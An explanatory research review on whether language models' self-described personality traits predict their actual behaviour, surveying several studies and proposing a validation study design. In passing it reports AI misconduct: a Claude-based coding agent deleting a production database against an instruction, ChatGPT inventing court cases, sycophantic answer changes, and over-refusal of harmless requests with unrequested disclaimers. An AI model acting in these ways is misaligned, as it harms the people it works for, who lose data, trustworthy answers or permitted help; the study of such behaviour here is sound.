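In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then tested them on five behavioural measures adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they had each model choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after telling it that some would win points and others would lose them. To measure sycophancy, they gave each model a moral dilemma, then repeated it with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer. The other three measures covered social bias and two kinds of honesty about the model's own confidence.

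About 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The largest Qwen model matched the expected direction in 82 per cent of cases and was the only model clearly better than chance, although GPT-4o reached 68 per cent.

A model's self-description can predict its behaviour without matching the direction found in humans. If models that called themselves agreeable were reliably less sycophantic, their self-descriptions would predict sycophancy, but this analysis would count the result as a mismatch. The results for individual models also come from repeated runs of one model under different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds. They show whether a model's conduct shifts along with its self-description, but not whether agreeable-sounding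 models behave better than others.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues used prompts to give the models a persona, then tried to predict from a model's scores whether it had received an agreeable one. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong predictor, with standardized regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 across three ways of writing the persona, but sycophancy was a weak one, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32. A persona with high self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking. In these two tasks, the prompts mostly changed the models' self-reports rather than their behaviour.

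The Big Five might be the wrong traits for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this by writing 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and factor analysis of the direct statements gave five factors.

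Each of the 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times, which gave 2,500 replies for measuring behaviour. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
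| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't fully explain this, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, which people judged more reliably than any other trait. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-report put it far below the average model in guardedness, but raters placed it slightly above average.

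Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

This is the best evidence so far on differences between models, because it includes independent human ratings and reports their reliability. The intervals for single factors are wide, so it does not rule out a useful correlation for any one trait. Format may also be part of the problem, since Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios and with direct statements and got unrelated rankings of the models.

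### Advice and public failures

An assistant's behaviour consists largely of advice, and Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used this advice as their measure in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They took statements from human questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, reworded them to describe the advice a model gives, and turned each one into realistic dilemmas with two possible actions, one expressing the trait. Three people checked each dilemma, and 2,262 dilemmas remained. Ten people chose between the two actions in each dilemma, and 25 models gave advice in their own words, 20 times per dilemma. Another model matched each reply to one of the two actions.

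In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

To compare advice with self-reports, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed. This was sensible because a generally empathetic adviser can still recommend against the empathetic option when it is plainly a bad idea. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

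That contrast is less serious than it sounds, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale need not correspond to choosing the impulsive action in half of a particular set of dilemmas. A different set could have given 30 per cent. It matters more that self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked against one another. Taubenfeld and colleagues had matched the statements closely to the dilemmas, so vague questionnaire items can't easily explain this failure. Because the models had to commit to one option, the results don't show how often they would give such firm advice unprompted.

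*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* covers a much wider range of traits but has no measure of behaviour for each model. Its 22 models rated themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, one pair at a time. In the closed models' ratings, traits went together much as they do in people's ratings of fictional characters. For instance, a model that rated itself kind tended to give itself the other traits that kind characters have.

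The paper compares these ratings with reported failures. Nearly all the models rated themselves knowledgeable, but lawyers have filed briefs containing court cases that ChatGPT invented. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands.

Such cases show that a model with a favourable self-description can fail badly, but testing whether the description predicts behaviour would require each model's failure rate on the same tasks. A model with a self-rating of 90 for obedience might still break fewer rules than one with a self-rating of 60. Where nearly every model has the same high self-rating, the ratings vary too little to predict differences in behaviour.

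### A test with the likelihoods of replies

The study with the most similar method is *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, which measured behaviour through log-probabilities. It used 104 real requests and dilemmas, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and completed personality and values questionnaires. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it. A model's score for a trait was the average log-probability of the replies linked to that trait.

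For each of eight open models, the researchers ranked the five traits by questionnaire score and again by reply likelihood, then correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.26 with the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 0.11 with a ten-item version. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.77.

The rank correlations for individual models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 with the longer questionnaire, but each compares only five traits. With so few, even 0.90 would not be statistically significant for a single model in a two-sided test. The average over eight models is more convincing.

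Long replies get lower log-probabilities, so a trait can rank low because its replies are long. Dividing by the number of tokens did not make the two methods agree. But the study did not subtract a reference value for each reply, and it compared the order of traits within a model. A comparison across models could give a different result, because every model would score the same replies.

The questionnaire profiles of held-out human participants predicted which replies they would identify with, so the materials were related to personality. The same link was weak or absent in the models.

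Part of the explanation is that models can tell what a questionnaire item measures. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.83 at recognizing the trait behind items in the longer questionnaire and 0.09 for the realistic replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to be less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variance explained by the trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent, so much of the models' consistency had depended on obvious wording.

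This is a bad sign for adjectives, which are about as obvious as an item can be. But the study compared ratings on a numbered scale with likelihoods of replies, so the two measures differed in both format and content. An adjective profile scores self-descriptions by likelihood, which the study did not test. Running the 100 markers on the same eight models would show whether removing the numbered scale improves the match with reply likelihoods.

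### Training a trait into a model

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Persona Cartography* (2026), which trained adapters (small sets of extra weights added to an existing model) to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits. For each adapter, a second model wrote pairs of replies, one showing the intended trait level and the other its opposite, and the training favoured the first. The adapted model then trained on its own reflections about its character and on conversations with itself.

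Each of the ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct changed its target trait more than the other four. This held both on TRAIT's multiple-choice questions and in ordinary text rated by another model, which the researchers had calibrated against a human-validated panel. Scaling up an adapter's weights generally strengthened its effect, and adding two adapters roughly combined their effects. The researchers also trained adapters for five other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but ran the full set of tests only on Llama.

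The adapters also affected behaviour outside the personality tests. Gemma 3 27B's responses become increasingly frustrated when it can't solve an impossible problem. Over eight turns, an adapter for high neuroticism increased this frustration and one for low neuroticism reduced it. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests, possibly because the training description of agreeableness included concern for others as well as compliance.

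These effects on behaviour are much larger than those Han and colleagues found with persona prompts. Training can evidently change how a model acts along with how it describes or presents itself.

The adapters also had side effects. With higher agreeableness, Llama resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful replies but also refused more harmless requests. Scaling the adapters up by large factors lowered scores on a general knowledge test, though less in bigger models.

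As a control, the researchers trained an adapter in the same way with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. When a user wrongly objected to an answer, the control adapter changed how often Llama apologized by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Comparing a trained model only with the original would therefore attribute effects of the training itself to the trait.

The researchers also looked for dimensions without starting from human trait labels. They generated 2,500 conversations between Llama and simulated users, then asked 72 either-or questions at the end of each. Factor analysis gave four factors, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution. These factors describe how one model varies between conversations and may not describe how models differ from one another. But they are closer than the Big Five to what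 an assistant does day to day, and a profile based on them might predict its behaviour better.

A less favourable result comes from an unpublished project on the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The project trained adapters for 134 trait words, including all 100 of Goldberg's markers. Its research log, *Personality in weight space*, reports Big Five Inventory scores for the 100 marker adapters and ratings of their replies to 24 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the replies without being told which adapter had produced each one.

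Self-reports and ratings correlated at 0.40 for extraversion and 0.32 for conscientiousness, but only 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. Questionnaire neuroticism correlated weakly with rated emotional stability (−0.23), in the expected direction.

The questionnaire was probably a large part of the problem. Before any training, the model averaged 4.64 out of 5 on items worded towards a trait and 2.88 on reversed ones, which shows a strong tendency to agree. According to a draft write-up, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), TRAIT separated high-pole from low-pole adapters on all five traits, while the questionnaire did so on only two. A trained change can therefore appear in a model's scores on one test but not on another. These results come from working notes on one small model, but they are a good reason to try the adjective method on the same adapters, which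 are public.

### Why training can create the correlation

If a company trains some of its staff to arrive on time and to describe themselves as punctual, then across the whole staff, people who call themselves punctual will tend to arrive earlier. This is little evidence that self-description predicts punctuality among the untrained staff, some of whom may call themselves punctual and arrive late every day.

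Trained models raise the same problem. In a simple version, the strength of training affects both measurements:

stated score = training + u

conduct = training + v

Here u and v are everything else that affects each measurement. Suppose a researcher trains five versions of a model at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so training strength has a variance of 2. If u and v are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the expected correlation between stated score and conduct is about 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. Among models without this training, only u and v vary, so the expected correlation is zero.

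*Persona Cartography* used training that targeted both self-description and behaviour, so it is unsurprising that both changed. The result shows that the tests can detect a deliberate change in character. For ordinary assistants, studies of differences that were not deliberately trained suggest that self-description and behaviour are often only weakly related.

### A validation study for adjective likelihoods

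A good study would have two stages. The first would change a model's behaviour and its self-description separately, to find out which of them the adjective scores follow. The second would test whether the scores predict differences in behaviour among models that nobody had altered for the study.

For the first stage, the researcher could train these versions of a model for the high and low ends of each trait:

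| Training examples | Adjective scores if they follow conduct |
|---|---|
| Replies that show the trait but never describe the model | move with the trait |
| Self-descriptions with no examples of conduct | stay put, unless conduct also changes |
| Both | move with the trait |
| Neutral examples (control) | stay put |

The self-description version is the most informative, because if its adjective scores rise as much as the others' while its behaviour stays the same, the scores reflect a learned description.

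Each version should come in at least two strengths, which can be made by multiplying an adapter's weights by 0.5 or 1. *Personality Vector* (2025) describes another method, which subtracts a pretrained model's parameters from those of a version trained on one trait and adds a multiple of the difference to other models. Doubling the multiple may not double the trait, so the researcher should check that rated conduct rises with strength before treating the strengths as known trait levels.

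Five traits, two directions, three kinds of training and two strengths would give 60 trained versions of each base model, plus controls. Using four base models from different developers would guard against a result that holds only for Llama.

The training text must not contain the adjectives used for scoring. A model trained on text that keeps calling it "talkative" will give that word a higher probability whether or not it talks more. The 100 marker adapters for Qwen have this drawback, because each started from a description of one marker. A researcher who used one of them would have to leave at least that adjective and its close synonyms out of the scoring.

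The tasks should differ from the training examples and should not name the trait. They might include:

| Trait | Task | What the judges record |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | chat with a user who gives short answers | how often the model starts a topic |
| Agreeableness | reply to a user who is rude about a correct answer | how considerate the reply is |
| Conscientiousness | merge two long lists that contradict each other | whether the model checks for conflicts and reports them |
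| Neuroticism | work on a puzzle with no solution | signs of distress over several turns |
| Openness | suggest ways to spend a free weekend | how unusual and varied the ideas are |

Some of these tasks need several versions to separate the trait from other influences on behaviour. A small model may miss a contradiction because it can't follow the lists, so the judges should record whether it tried to check for one. In the agreeableness task, giving in to the user should count separately from being considerate.

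The judges should see the replies in random order, without the model's name, training or scores. The researcher should also remove remarks such as "as a careful assistant", so that the model's descriptions of itself don't influence the ratings of its behaviour.

People should judge at least some of the replies. In Contreras's study, self-reported responsiveness matched language models' ratings far better than people's ratings, so using only automated judges would have made the self-reports look fairly accurate. Automated judges could still rate most of the replies if their ratings agreed with people's on a large shared sample.

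The same study gives an idea of how many human ratings are necessary. A typical model received 37, and the reliability of the averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the factor. To raise reliability from r to R, the number of ratings has to grow by a factor of:

R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 90 ratings per model for the most reliable factor and about 330 for the least reliable. The extra ratings should cover new replies and tasks, because more ratings of the same few replies would not show how a model usually behaves.

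Each model would also take a questionnaire, with equal numbers of forward and reversed items and a new conversation for every question. The researcher could then compare how well the questionnaire and the adjectives predict the same conduct ratings. A fair comparison would fit the prediction formula on some model families and test it on a family left out. It should also include a simple baseline, such as human ratings of two or three ordinary replies from each model. If those ratings predict the remaining conduct better than 100 adjectives do, there is little reason to use self-descriptions to predict conduct.

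The second stage needs at least 50 ordinary models, from as many developers as possible, tested with the same prompts, tasks and judges. Its main result, from an analysis fixed in advance, would be one correlation for each trait between the adjective score and rated conduct.

Each trait score should also predict conduct related to that trait better than it predicts conduct related to the other four. If the adjective scores for different traits are strongly correlated across models, as questionnaire scores were for Zierahn and colleagues, a single tendency towards favourable self-description could correlate with good conduct of every kind. A validation study would then appear to have validated several separate traits.
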